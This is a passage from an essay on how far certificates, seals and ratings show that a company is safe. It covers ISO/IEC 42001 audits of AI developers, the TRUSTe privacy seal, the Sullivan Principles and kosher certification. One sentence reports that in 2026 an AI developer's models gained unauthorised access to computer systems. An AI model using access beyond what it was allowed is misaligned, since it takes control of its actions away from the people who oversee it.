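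The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, one certifier, describes a first visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor reads the company's AI policy, risk assessment and list of chosen safeguards, talks to senior managers, and agrees which activities the certificate will cover. A colleague of the auditor reviews the results before the second visit can go ahead.

On the second visit, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, look at records and test a sample of the safeguards. The company must already have completed an internal audit and a management review. It must also show that its AI risk assessment is relevant to what it does, so a developer of powerful models could not expect to pass if it left out misuse.

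The auditors then grade any problems they found. A major one, such as a missing process, delays the certificate until they have checked the correction. For a minor one, the company only needs to propose a correction. LRQA issues the certificate after another internal review, and auditors normally come back every six months. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes annual visits instead. The certificate lasts three years, and renewing it requires another full visit.

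LRQA tells its clients that auditors look only at samples and may miss problems. It also keeps its reports confidential unless the client agrees to share them or the accreditation body asks for them, so the public learns that a company passed but usually not what the auditors found. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did announce that its first follow-up audit, in November 2025, had produced no findings, but a company with a long list of minor problems would have little reason to publish it.

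### What the company decides for itself

The standard's full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). Under the standard, the company decides which of its activities the system covers, writes its own AI policy, and sets its own objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". It also sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and its own managers approve any risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

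An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 safeguards, called controls, but a company can leave out any of them if it gives a reason. Those it keeps often require it to have a process. The control on testing, for example, requires the company to define and document how it checks its AI systems and to specify criteria for using those checks, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that gives a novice any useful help with a biological weapon, and another accepts a moderate amount of help. Both can write down their threshold, test against it, keep the records and get the same certificate.

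Some of the requirements are still valuable. Companies are expected to keep logs while a system is in use, plan how to tell users about incidents, and give staff a way to raise concerns. The guidance recommends anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. A careless company without these measures would have to introduce them, and might become more careful as a result.

But a developer can document and follow a process that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't address whether staff understand what they are building. It requires them to be competent through education, training or experience. An engineer with an excellent degree meets that requirement and may still approve thousands of lines of AI-written code without reading them. The paper proposes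 that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to answer without AI assistance, and halt the work if nobody could explain it.

Specialists largely agree on the certificate's limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it shows that a process for handling risks has been audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal to add technical checks for machines such as self-driving cars, also notes that the standard doesn't certify a deployed system as safe or secure.

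### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001

CEPA lists six large companies with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and announcements by AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic (2025) describe what it covers.

| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | Four AI services, including Bedrock, which offers customers a choice of models |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, including model development |
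| Google | Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| IBM | The Granite language models |
| Microsoft | Models sold through Azure AI Foundry, and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |

The certificates differ in what they cover. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover model development as well as products. A certificate for a cloud service or an app may leave out the teams that train the most capable models, whose work includes many of the practices that matter for severe harm. Comparing two certified companies therefore requires checking that the auditors looked at the same activities. Raters cause similar confusion when they score companies on different qualities under the same name.

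CEPA's list includes neither Meta nor xAI. xAI (2026) mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in its safety framework as a standard it consults. Is their absence a bad sign when so many competitors are certified?

Suppose that 30% of developers are safer, and that 95% of safer developers and 85% of less safe ones hold the certificate. A certified developer then has a 32% chance of being safer, barely above the base rate, while an uncertified one has a 12.5% chance. Even if every safer developer were certified, a certified developer's chance of being safer would stay below 34%, because 85% of less safe developers would also hold the certificate.

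These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how much a missing certificate should count against a company. Companies often seek the certificate because corporate customers want reassurance. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has less reason to apply than Amazon does. A missing certificate may therefore reflect a company's customer base more than its safety practices.

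Certified companies also have serious failures. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems. The auditors may still have been right to certify it, because the standard requires a company to react to failures, find their causes and correct them, and Anthropic did investigate and change its procedures. OpenAI's certificate covers its consumer products, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. An ISO auditor checks whether OpenAI sets criteria and tests against them, while the institute judged the product by its own criteria.

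An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that outside auditors found a working process for managing AI risks in the activities it covers, but not that the remaining risks are small or that the company is safer than another certificate holder.

### Why people infer more than a label says

Companies do not always encourage such a narrow reading. Google Cloud does, stating that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Anthropic, however, said its certificate underscored its "commitment to AI safety" and hoped it would reassure the public. Anthropic's description isn't false, since building the management system took work, but a reader could easily conclude that an auditor had found its models safe.

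Psychologists call this kind of overreach the halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to think better of other qualities they haven't observed. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that officers' ratings of their soldiers' physique, intelligence and character agreed more closely than seemed plausible.

Jonathon Schuldt, Dominique Muller and Norbert Schwarz studied the effect with ethical claims about food in *The "Fair Trade" Effect* (2012). In their first experiment, participants who read that a chocolate was fair trade, meaning that its producers had been paid fairly, thought it had fewer calories than participants who did not read this. In the second experiment, participants saw no fair trade label. Some read that the chocolate company gave its workers excellent wages and health care, and others read that it paid poor wages and provided no health care. Participants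 with strong ethical views about food judged the chocolate to be lower in calories when the company treated its workers well, and accordingly thought that people could eat it more often.

Giving people the correct figure may not fix this. In an earlier experiment (*The "Organic" Path to Obesity?*, 2010), Schuldt and Schwarz found that people judged organic cookies to have fewer calories than ordinary ones even when the nutrition labels listed the same number.

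Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair's *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2015) extended the finding from labels to companies' good works. People who tasted a wine rated it more highly if they had learned that the winery gave to charity. The effect was weaker when people thought a company was acting out of self-interest. Praise from a pope or a children's charity looks less self-interested than an AI developer's own advertising, so it may produce a stronger halo effect.

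The comparison with food has limits. Paying cocoa farmers fairly doesn't change the calories in a chocolate bar, so one tells us nothing about the other. But a company's ethics may have some connection with its safety practices, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggested, so a small change of mind can be justified, though a large one would be a mistake. Someone who hears moral praise of a developer and raises their estimate of the chance that it is safer from 30% to 60% is treating the praise as 3.5 times as likely for a safer developer as for a less safe one. Very few of the endorsements discussed so far could support that.

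The people in these experiments were also making quick judgements about snacks and wine. A legislator or a company signing a large contract has more reason to ask what an endorsement covers. But shoppers can check a guess about chocolate by reading the packet, and there is no similar way to check a developer's security or internal testing. I expect the halo to be weaker among professional buyers than among the general public, but the food studies can't settle this. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same description of an AI developer, telling only one group that a religious leader had praised its ethics, and asking both how well the developer protects its models from theft.

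## The TRUSTe privacy seal

Nobody has yet measured whether certified AI developers are safer than uncertified ones, but a researcher has made that comparison for websites. From 1997, a nonprofit called TRUSTe let websites display a seal about how they handled visitors' personal data. The researcher found that by 2006, popular sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

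### A seal that websites paid for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, and CommerceNet, an association of companies interested in online trade, developed the TRUSTe seal in 1996 under the name eTRUST. *A Description of the eTRUST Model* (Blackburn, Fena and Wang, 1997) sets out the plan. The founders wanted to reassure people who were nervous about shopping online and to ward off government regulation. Businesses would pay to license the seal, and sponsors would fund the first two years. A site would have to explain what personal data it collected, why, and who else might receive it. eTRUST would review each site before licensing it, follow up with spot checks and professional audits, and revoke the licences of serious offenders.

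The programme that followed was milder, with TRUSTe relying mainly on applicants' self-assessments and user complaints. It also judged sites largely by their own privacy policies, so a site could share visitors' addresses if its policy disclosed this. Fran Maier, who ran TRUSTe for most of the 2000s, says in Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011), "We hold the companies to whatever promises they have made."

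Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal. A fact sheet from TRUSTe (2007) reports $4.4 million in seal revenue for 2006 and about 2,490 participating sites. It lists AOL, Intuit and Microsoft as sponsors, and Microsoft also displayed the seal. TRUSTe was a nonprofit, but in the US tax category for business leagues rather than charities.

TRUSTe almost never withdrew a seal. In 2006 it received 3,257 complaints and expelled one company, though more than a thousand of the complaints were about passwords and bills, and TRUSTe classed only 13 as violations of a privacy policy. The previous year's figures are harder to excuse. TRUSTe also expelled one company that year, but an earlier fact sheet lists 592 scans of members' sites, 294 of which ended in failure or probation. Many of the faults were technical, such as a seal that didn't link to its verification page, but 23 were cases of collecting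 personal data without a link to a privacy statement.

TRUSTe could also miss serious abuse that users reported. After complaints in 2004, it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy ruled this out.

Maier told Xconomy that TRUSTe never had enough money to automate its checks. Meanwhile, a competitor was winning clients by proving that its "Hacker Safe" certificate increased their sales. Maier proposed turning TRUSTe into a for-profit company, and the board agreed only after Maier threatened to resign. Most clients didn't mind the change, which took effect in 2008. Venture capital firms invested $10 million.

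### Edelman's comparison of half a million sites

Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, published the final version of his study as *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011). The data are from January 2006, when TRUSTe was still a nonprofit. The conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), describes the sample as roughly half a million sites that were among the web's most popular according to a large American internet provider.

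To measure trustworthiness independently of the certifiers, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form it found, then counted the junk mail that arrived at each address. It used a separate virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman treated a site that failed these tests as untrustworthy.

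He ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network of business-funded organisations that handle consumer complaints. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules.

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine seal | No BBBOnLine seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
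| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 284 | 515,898 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 | 13,196 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, or 0.17%, and 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy ones, or 0.38%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.45, so the seal was evidence against a site. But nearly all popular sites passed the tests, so a visitor who noticed the seal should have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy only from 97.5% to 94.6%.

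BBBOnLine's ratio is about 2.4, but it depends on only three bad sites. If its members were no better than average, we would expect about seven, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman also repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, since complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test. The estimated effect of TRUSTe's seal shrank by about a third but remained negative and statistically significant. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage held in this check too, but the published estimate for it is negative, though not significant. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign than that BBBOnLine's was a good one.

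TRUSTe's membership also seems to have deteriorated. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% because it covers the whole membership, including less popular sites.) But Edelman had no old ratings, so he applied recent ones to the old member lists. Some sites may have become worse, or better, after they joined.

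The main objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe made this point in its reply, calling SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so the outcomes they cared about are the right test. For a visitor deciding whether to enter an email address, I think Edelman is right. But the study does not show that TRUSTe's members broke their privacy policies more often than other sites.

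TRUSTe also replied that two of the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third had been on its list by mistake. Removing those three would lower the untrustworthy share only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and had some interest in showing that its ratings were useful. But the software tested sites regardless of whether they had a seal.

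### The missed annual reviews

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, recommended private privacy seals as an alternative to regulation and cited TRUSTe as an example. In November 2014 it accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company annually, but according to the FTC (2015) it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that TRUSTe also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

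TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That was less than 5% of its seal revenue for 2006. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status. TRUSTe also had to report to the FTC every year on how it recertified companies under the law on children's online privacy, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014).

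TRUSTe had some 2,500 participating sites, so the 1,000 reviews it missed in seven years were probably a minority of those due, and the FTC did not allege that the companies whose reviews were missed had mistreated anyone's data. But visitors couldn't tell which seals were out of date. The misleading nonprofit label mattered because people may expect a nonprofit to put accuracy before sales. That expectation would have been wrong even while TRUSTe was a nonprofit, since Edelman's poor results come entirely from those years and the missed reviews began then.

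### How adverse selection works

If TRUSTe had handed out seals at random, its likelihood ratio would have been 1. The actual ratio was much lower, so untrustworthy sites must have been more likely than trustworthy ones to apply, to be approved, or both. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection.

Some visitors trust a seal and others ignore it. In the model in Edelman's 2006 draft, a site applies for a seal if

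*n* × *π* × *p* × *r* > *c*.

Here *n* is the number of visitors a year, *π* the profit on each sale, *p* the share of visitors who believe in the seal, *r* the increase in their chance of buying when they see it, and *c* the yearly cost of certification. If an unknown, honest shop has 100,000 visitors a year and makes $20 a sale, and the seal makes the 40% of visitors who believe in it one percentage point more likely to buy, the shop earns an extra $8,000. A famous honest shop with the same traffic gains perhaps $1,000, because its customers already trust it. An unknown site that also makes $15 by selling each customer's address earns $35 a sale, so the seal is worth $14,000 to it.

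| Site | Gain from the seal | Cost with a lax certifier | Cost with a strict certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous honest shop | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Unknown honest shop | $8,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Unknown site selling addresses | $14,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The lax certifier charges everyone $5,000 and checks little. The famous shop doesn't apply, but the unknown honest shop and the site that sells its customers' addresses do. If the three kinds of site are equally common, half of the sites with a seal sell addresses, compared with a third of all sites and none of those without a seal. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, close to TRUSTe's. The strict certifier makes applicants stop selling addresses. The site that sells them would lose more money by stopping than it would gain from the seal, so only the unknown honest shop applies, and the seal becomes a reliable sign of honesty.

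TRUSTe's history does not fit this pattern perfectly. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, although few customers needed reassurance about either company. Edelman suggests that the founding companies wanted to prevent regulation. Their good names gave the seal a reputation that later benefited more questionable sites.

Visitors should eventually notice that a seal is worthless, and then no site would pay for it. Edelman gives two reasons this may take a long time. People find it hard to trace junk mail to the site that caused it, and new internet users who had never seen the seal kept arriving.

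Search engines showed the same pattern. For 1,397 popular search terms, Edelman found that 5.9% of the advertisements on Google led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 3.0% of the first 50 ordinary results. Anyone could buy an advertisement, but a high place in the ordinary results depended partly on links from other sites, which are harder for a bad site to get.

### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

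Adverse selection depends on lax rules, and a certifier funded by its clients' fees has a reason to keep its rules lax. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, even when everyone understands what the certificate means.

In the model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not. A single certifier can measure quality accurately and announces in advance its fee and how much it will reveal. Buyers understand these rules and pay what they expect a good to be worth. Quality is fixed, and sellers have no other way to prove it.

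Suppose three sellers have goods worth $0, $50 and $100. If a certifier publishes each good's value, the first seller won't pay for a certificate. The certifier can charge the other two $49 each and earn $98. Suppose it instead gives an identical seal to anyone who pays. If all three sellers buy one, buyers value a good with the seal at the average, $50. They assume a good without the seal is worthless and offer nothing for it. At $49, every seller is $1 better off buying the seal, even the one with the $100 good. By revealing nothing about the goods' values, the certifier earns $147, which is 50% more than it would earn by publishing them. If some goods were worse than worthless, it would refuse only those, because buyers would otherwise pay less for goods with the seal.

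This model explains low standards better than it explains TRUSTe's likelihood ratio. In the model, every acceptable seller buys the seal, so having it is uninformative, whereas TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign because many good sites went without it. A missing certificate also matters a great deal in the model. Stahl and Strausz (2017) similarly argue that when sellers pay for certification, buyers suspect an uncertified seller of hiding something. Very few websites had a TRUSTe seal, so its absence did not arouse that suspicion.

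The result also depends on quality being fixed. If sellers can improve their products at some cost, a seal that reveals nothing gives them no reason to do so, as *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out. Even when sellers can improve quality, a monopoly certifier may prefer to reveal quality only imprecisely, according to Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*.

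Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but it did not do so in the market for web seals. BBBOnLine's detailed checks caused a backlog, it issued only 631 privacy seals, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. The competitor that worried Maier had attracted clients by showing that its certificate raised sales, but a certificate can raise sales without being accurate.

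### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

The TRUSTe case applies most directly to small AI companies. A start-up that wants to sell a chatbot to hospitals is in the same position as the unknown shop, and a careless start-up may gain more from a cheap certificate than a careful start-up with satisfied customers would.

The leading AI developers are already well known, but they may still have a lot to gain from a certificate, particularly if they have recently been criticised. Customers trusted a famous web shop partly because they had bought from it and nothing bad had happened, but using a chatbot for a year reveals almost nothing about whether its developer protects its models from theft or tests them thoroughly. Like TRUSTe's founders, leading developers might also hope that voluntary certification will delay regulation.

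Close public attention helps expose some failures. Outsiders, not TRUSTe, uncovered the known violations by its members, and far more journalists and researchers watch the leading AI developers than watched an ordinary website. An endorser that approved a developer with an obviously dangerous product would soon face questions. But no equivalent of SiteAdvisor exists for a company's internal security. Even if one did, a dozen developers would be too few to detect a difference like the one Edelman found, between failure rates of 5.4% and 2.5%.

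With a dozen clients instead of 2,500, a certifier could also spend months examining each one, and it would have no excuse for missing an annual review. But it would depend much more on each client's fees. TRUSTe hardly ever expelled anyone, even though it earned an average of only about $1,800 a year from each participating site. A certifier funded equally by five AI developers would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one. Some certifiers, such as kosher certifiers, have stayed credible while their clients paid them, but an AI certifier in this position would need a strong reason to refuse a client.

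## The Sullivan Principles in apartheid South Africa

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, wrote a code for how American companies in apartheid South Africa should treat their workers, and he hired a consultancy to grade them on it. The companies paid to be graded, much as websites paid TRUSTe, but every year some of them received failing grades. The grades gave investors some real information about conduct in the workplace. They also gave companies a response to people who thought that no American company should operate in South Africa, a position Sullivan himself took in 1987.

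### From withdrawal to a code of conduct

Apartheid was the system of racial segregation that South Africa's white government wrote into law from 1948. It denied the Black majority the vote and restricted where Black people could live and work. Sullivan joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and urged it to leave South Africa. According to The Harvard Crimson, he had not persuaded any company to withdraw by 1975, so he changed tactics. In March 1977 he published six principles, which General Motors and 11 other companies signed.

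Signatories promised to desegregate their canteens, locker rooms and workplaces, employ people fairly, and give equal pay for equal or comparable work. They also promised to train non-white workers for better jobs, promote more of them to management, and improve employees' housing, schooling and health care. The first version left out trade unions, partly because executives objected, according to *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), a history of the code in South African workplaces.

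Sullivan kept adding to the code. From 1979, companies had to accept the right of Black workers to form or join unions. In December 1984, after negotiating the wording with Sullivan, the signatories agreed to press the South African government to repeal the apartheid laws. Few companies normally campaign against the laws of a country where they do business.

### How Arthur D. Little graded the companies

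Sullivan hired Arthur D. Little, a Massachusetts consultancy, in 1978. Each year the signatories answered the firm's questionnaire, which had grown to 55 pages by 1984, and the firm published their grades. Its report for 1985 appears in the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986).

The graders first checked nine basic pass/fail requirements. One was a minimum wage at least 30% above an official subsistence level for a family of five or six. That level allowed a Black worker only two pairs of underwear and three pairs of socks a year. Companies that met all nine requirements could earn up to 60 points for supporting education outside the company, training and promoting their own workers, and helping local communities. In 1985, companies that completed the full questionnaire scored between 1 and 53. Arthur D. Little set the grade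 boundaries based on how the scores were spread, so a company could drop a grade without doing any less because others had done more.

| Grade in 1985 | Operations graded |
|---|---|
| I, making good progress | 36 |
| II, making progress | 88 |
| III, needs to become more active | 22 |

These 146 operations belonged to 112 companies, some of which had several subsidiaries with different grades. Another 66 signatories received no grade, mostly because new ones did not have to report until the end of their first full financial year. A company could therefore call itself a signatory for a year or more before anyone assessed it.

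The companies paid for all this through annual fees, which by 1985 ranged from $1,200 to $8,400 depending on their worldwide sales. Well over a hundred companies paid, so Arthur D. Little did not have much to lose by giving any one of them a failing grade. The programme also removed far more members than TRUSTe did. It dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber, 1984), a critical report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. But it dropped them for not paying or not reporting, so the removals are weak evidence of how these companies treated workers.

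Outside accountants had to verify only four figures: total payroll, the number of employees, spending on education and community programmes, and how far the lowest wage exceeded the subsistence level. Nobody expected them to judge whether a factory was really desegregated or whether its benefits were equal. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading, told Huber he knew no way to make the ratings foolproof, because "you're comparing apples and potatoes here."

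### What investors did with the grades

By late 1986 about 20 American states had a law or policy on selling shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Many of the laws exempted companies that had signed the Principles, though Connecticut's exempted only those with one of the top two grades. Universities also used the Principles. The University of North Carolina at Greensboro ordered the sale of its holdings in Cadbury Schweppes and Dun & Bradstreet because neither had signed.

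These rules gave companies a strong reason to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reports that the number of American signatories rose from 128 to 178 in the year to October 1985, and that Weedon credited pressure from bills in Congress. Sixteen of the new signatories had belonged before. One was Loctite, a manufacturer whose chief lawyer had told Huber a year earlier that the compulsory fee was "low-grade blackmail".

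As more companies signed, a signature became less informative. In March 1985, North Carolina's equity fund held shares in 53 companies with South African business, of which 44 had signed. By the end of the year, it held shares in 47 such companies, and all but one had signed. A state legislative committee had drafted a bill that spared every signatory, but in December 1986 the committee voted to require a passing grade as well.

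That was only a small improvement, because 85% of the graded operations passed. Suppose 30% of all graded operations treated their workers notably well. Even if every one of these passed, a pass would raise the chance that an operation was among them only from 30% to 35%. Investors could have learned much more from the top grade, which only a quarter of the operations received, but laws like Connecticut's treated grades I and II alike.

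### What the grades captured

The evidence on wages is fairly good, since accountants checked it. In 1985, 143 of the 146 operations paid the required minimum, and outside rural areas their lowest-paid employees earned on average 56% more than the subsistence level. One new signatory had to raise its lowest wages by 25% to qualify. Several signatories that did not have to report that year tried the questionnaire anyway and scored between 2 and 16 points out of 60. The programme may have improved its older members, or the better companies may have joined first. Either way, the scores seem to have distinguished companies that had worked on the code for years from those that had not.

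The claims about desegregation and equal pay deserve less trust. All but one of the operations reported in 1985 that they had desegregated, but no accountant had to check. In 1980, Colgate-Palmolive had the highest grade while its workers were complaining to a union organiser about separate toilets and canteens. At an international labour conference that year, a trade unionist pointed out that a company could replace a "Whites Only" sign with one reading "Senior Staff Only".

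Every operation reported equal pay for equal work, but few Black and white employees did the same work, so a company could keep this promise and still pay most Black workers far less. Schmidt (1982), in *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*, made this point with the programme's own figures for 1981. Of the Black African workers at signatory companies, 72% had unskilled or semi-skilled jobs, compared with 3% of the white workers, and 97% of managers were white. Promotion remained slow. The 1985 report called a fall in the share of vacancies going to workers who were not white its "major disappointment". Black workers filled only 18% of vacancies for supervisors, down from 26% a year earlier. The graders deserve some credit for publishing this, since the companies they graded were paying them.

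The grades matched workers' own priorities least on trade unions. Colgate held the top grade but spent 16 months in 1980 and 1981 resisting a Black workers' union. Borg-Warner, a maker of car parts, recognised a union in 1980 and then agreed to more than double its minimum monthly wage, but it received a failing grade that October. The graders may have had good reasons, since Borg-Warner had done badly on other parts of the code. But a worker who thought a union mattered more than a shared canteen would have ranked Borg-Warner above Colgate. Three years after the government began to legalise Black unions, only nine American companies had signed agreements with one, while 31 companies held the top grade.

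The unions still used the code. Chris Bonner, who organised Colgate's workers, wrote to Sullivan and cited the company's own promises to argue against it, and a Black shop steward invoked the Principles when a foreman ordered workers out of the white changing room. Colgate recognised the union in August 1981, after a consumer boycott and a vote to strike. Seidman's *Monitoring Multinationals* similarly concludes that companies complied only under sustained pressure from the anti-apartheid movement, and that managers based their idea of good citizenship on whatever the monitors emphasised. A Mobil executive who chaired the signatories' own committee made a related complaint to Huber, saying he wanted companies to earn points for providing qualified teachers, not just new classrooms.

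### The case for staying and the case against it

Supporters of the code could point to benefits. By 1983, signatories had spent $78 million on projects for South Africans who were not white, and in 1985 they were supporting 332 schools. A group of them persuaded a government minister to open a technical college to all races. Pat Horn, a white union activist, recalled that workers at American companies and signatories generally fared better than those at South African firms. Because the grades were public, a company with a low grade had to explain itself to its shareholders, unlike signatories of an ungraded pledge such as the Rome Call.

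Some Black South Africans wanted the companies to stay. Gatsha Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, called their presence "morally imperative". Others, including Bishop Desmond Tutu, wanted economic pressure on the government and rejected the code. "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable," Tutu told Schmidt. It is hard to know how most people felt, because South African law treated support for sanctions as treason.

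Schmidt's main objection was that the code could do little for most of South Africa's workers who were not white, even if companies kept all their promises. In 1981 the signatories employed only about 0.7% of these workers. Meanwhile, American companies supplied 44% of the country's petroleum products and 70% of its computers, which helped the white government keep the economy strong and suppress dissent. The code also fell short for the signatories' own employees, 1,148 of whom still had no legal right in 1985 to live with their families near their work.

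None of this lowered a company's grade. According to the *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category*, the top grade in 1985 went to the oil companies Exxon and Mobil and to six computer makers, including IBM. They may well have treated their workers better than most companies did. But an investor who wanted to know which companies were most useful to the apartheid state would have learned nothing from the grade, or might have been misled by it.

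Companies used their grades in this argument. Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985) surveyed the 50 largest American industrial companies and found that most of those in South Africa were quick to mention their high ratings when asked about leaving. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill decided it was better to own shares in signatories than to sell everything. It might have kept the shares without the code, since its officials also doubted that selling would achieve much. But the code gave it a respectable position between doing nothing and selling a large part of its portfolio.

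### Why Sullivan gave up on the code

In 1985 Sullivan said he would call for American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended by 31 May 1987. Three days after that deadline, with apartheid still in place, he asked the companies to withdraw within nine months. He also asked the US government to impose a trade embargo on South Africa and break off diplomatic relations. He still called the code "a catalyst for change" and said that many companies had made great strides. But he said that the main pillars of apartheid remained and that Black people still could not vote.

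After Sullivan ended his support, a council of 104 chief executives rejected a general withdrawal from South Africa and promised to keep following the code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. The council's leaders included the head of Colgate-Palmolive. When a reporter asked whether the Principles could survive his departure, Sullivan answered, "Well, they kept the Ten Commandments without Moses." The companies kept the code that carried his name and the good grades they had already earned.

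More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before his announcement, but some kept business ties to the operations they sold. General Motors and IBM sold theirs to local businessmen in 1986 but continued to supply them with goods and technology.

Sullivan's change of mind is good evidence that the companies had not captured him, even though he sat on the board of one of them and they paid for his programme. It did not make the old grades wrong, because a company that paid well and trained Black managers in 1985 had still done so. Sullivan had changed his mind about whether such a company should be in South Africa at all.

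### The same objection to ranking AI developers

Some critics of AI development object to endorsements on similar grounds, as Tristan Harris did over Olah's appearance at the Vatican and Dylan Baker did over companies' meetings with religious leaders. If no company can yet build superintelligent AI safely, a ranking shows the public which company is best at something that none should be doing, and the top company can cite its rank whenever someone proposes halting development.

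AI developers who worry about safety usually defend their work by saying that if they stopped, less careful competitors would continue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives this reason. American firms in South Africa made a similar argument. It is reasonable if the competitors would continue, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to stay in business. A safety ranking can't test the argument, because it compares developers with one another and not with a world in which some of them had stopped.

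A better reply is that better security and testing at an AI developer could prevent the catastrophe these critics fear, whereas desegregating a canteen did nothing to give Black South Africans the vote. A ranking of AI developers is therefore more useful than Sullivan's grades were, including to people who would prefer a halt but do not expect one. But the ranking does not show that the best developer is safe enough. Arthur D. Little graded companies largely against one another, and a rater who did the same with AI developers would put one of them first even if all were dangerously careless.

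A rater can reduce this problem by stating separately whether any developer meets an acceptable standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute did something similar for a single product when it graded ChatGPT for Teens and also told parents to keep teenagers off it. An endorser that thinks AI development is acceptable only under certain conditions could also follow Sullivan's 1985 example by announcing those conditions in advance and setting a date for withdrawing its support if they are not met.

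## Kosher certification

The rabbis who run kosher agencies judge food themselves because they are experts in Jewish dietary law, whereas Leon Sullivan left the grading of companies to consultants. Food companies pay the agencies for certification, as websites paid for TRUSTe's seal, yet the large American agencies seem to make very few mistakes. Their record is good evidence that a religious body can certify paying clients honestly.

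Jewish dietary law forbids some foods, such as pork, and the mixing of meat with milk. It also requires that a specially trained slaughterer kill animals for meat. Shoppers can't taste whether a chicken is kosher, and one that isn't won't make them ill. Its kosher status is hidden from them, much as an AI developer's internal testing is hidden from the public. Kosher agencies are therefore more relevant to AI than certifiers whose mistakes quickly become obvious.

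### From butchers' fraud to trusted symbols

In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Estimates from trade associations and consumer groups ranged from 50% to 65%. Kosher meat was expensive to produce because it needed supervision from slaughter to sale, so a butcher who sold ordinary meat as kosher made a large profit. The trade was also notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and murder for hire. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

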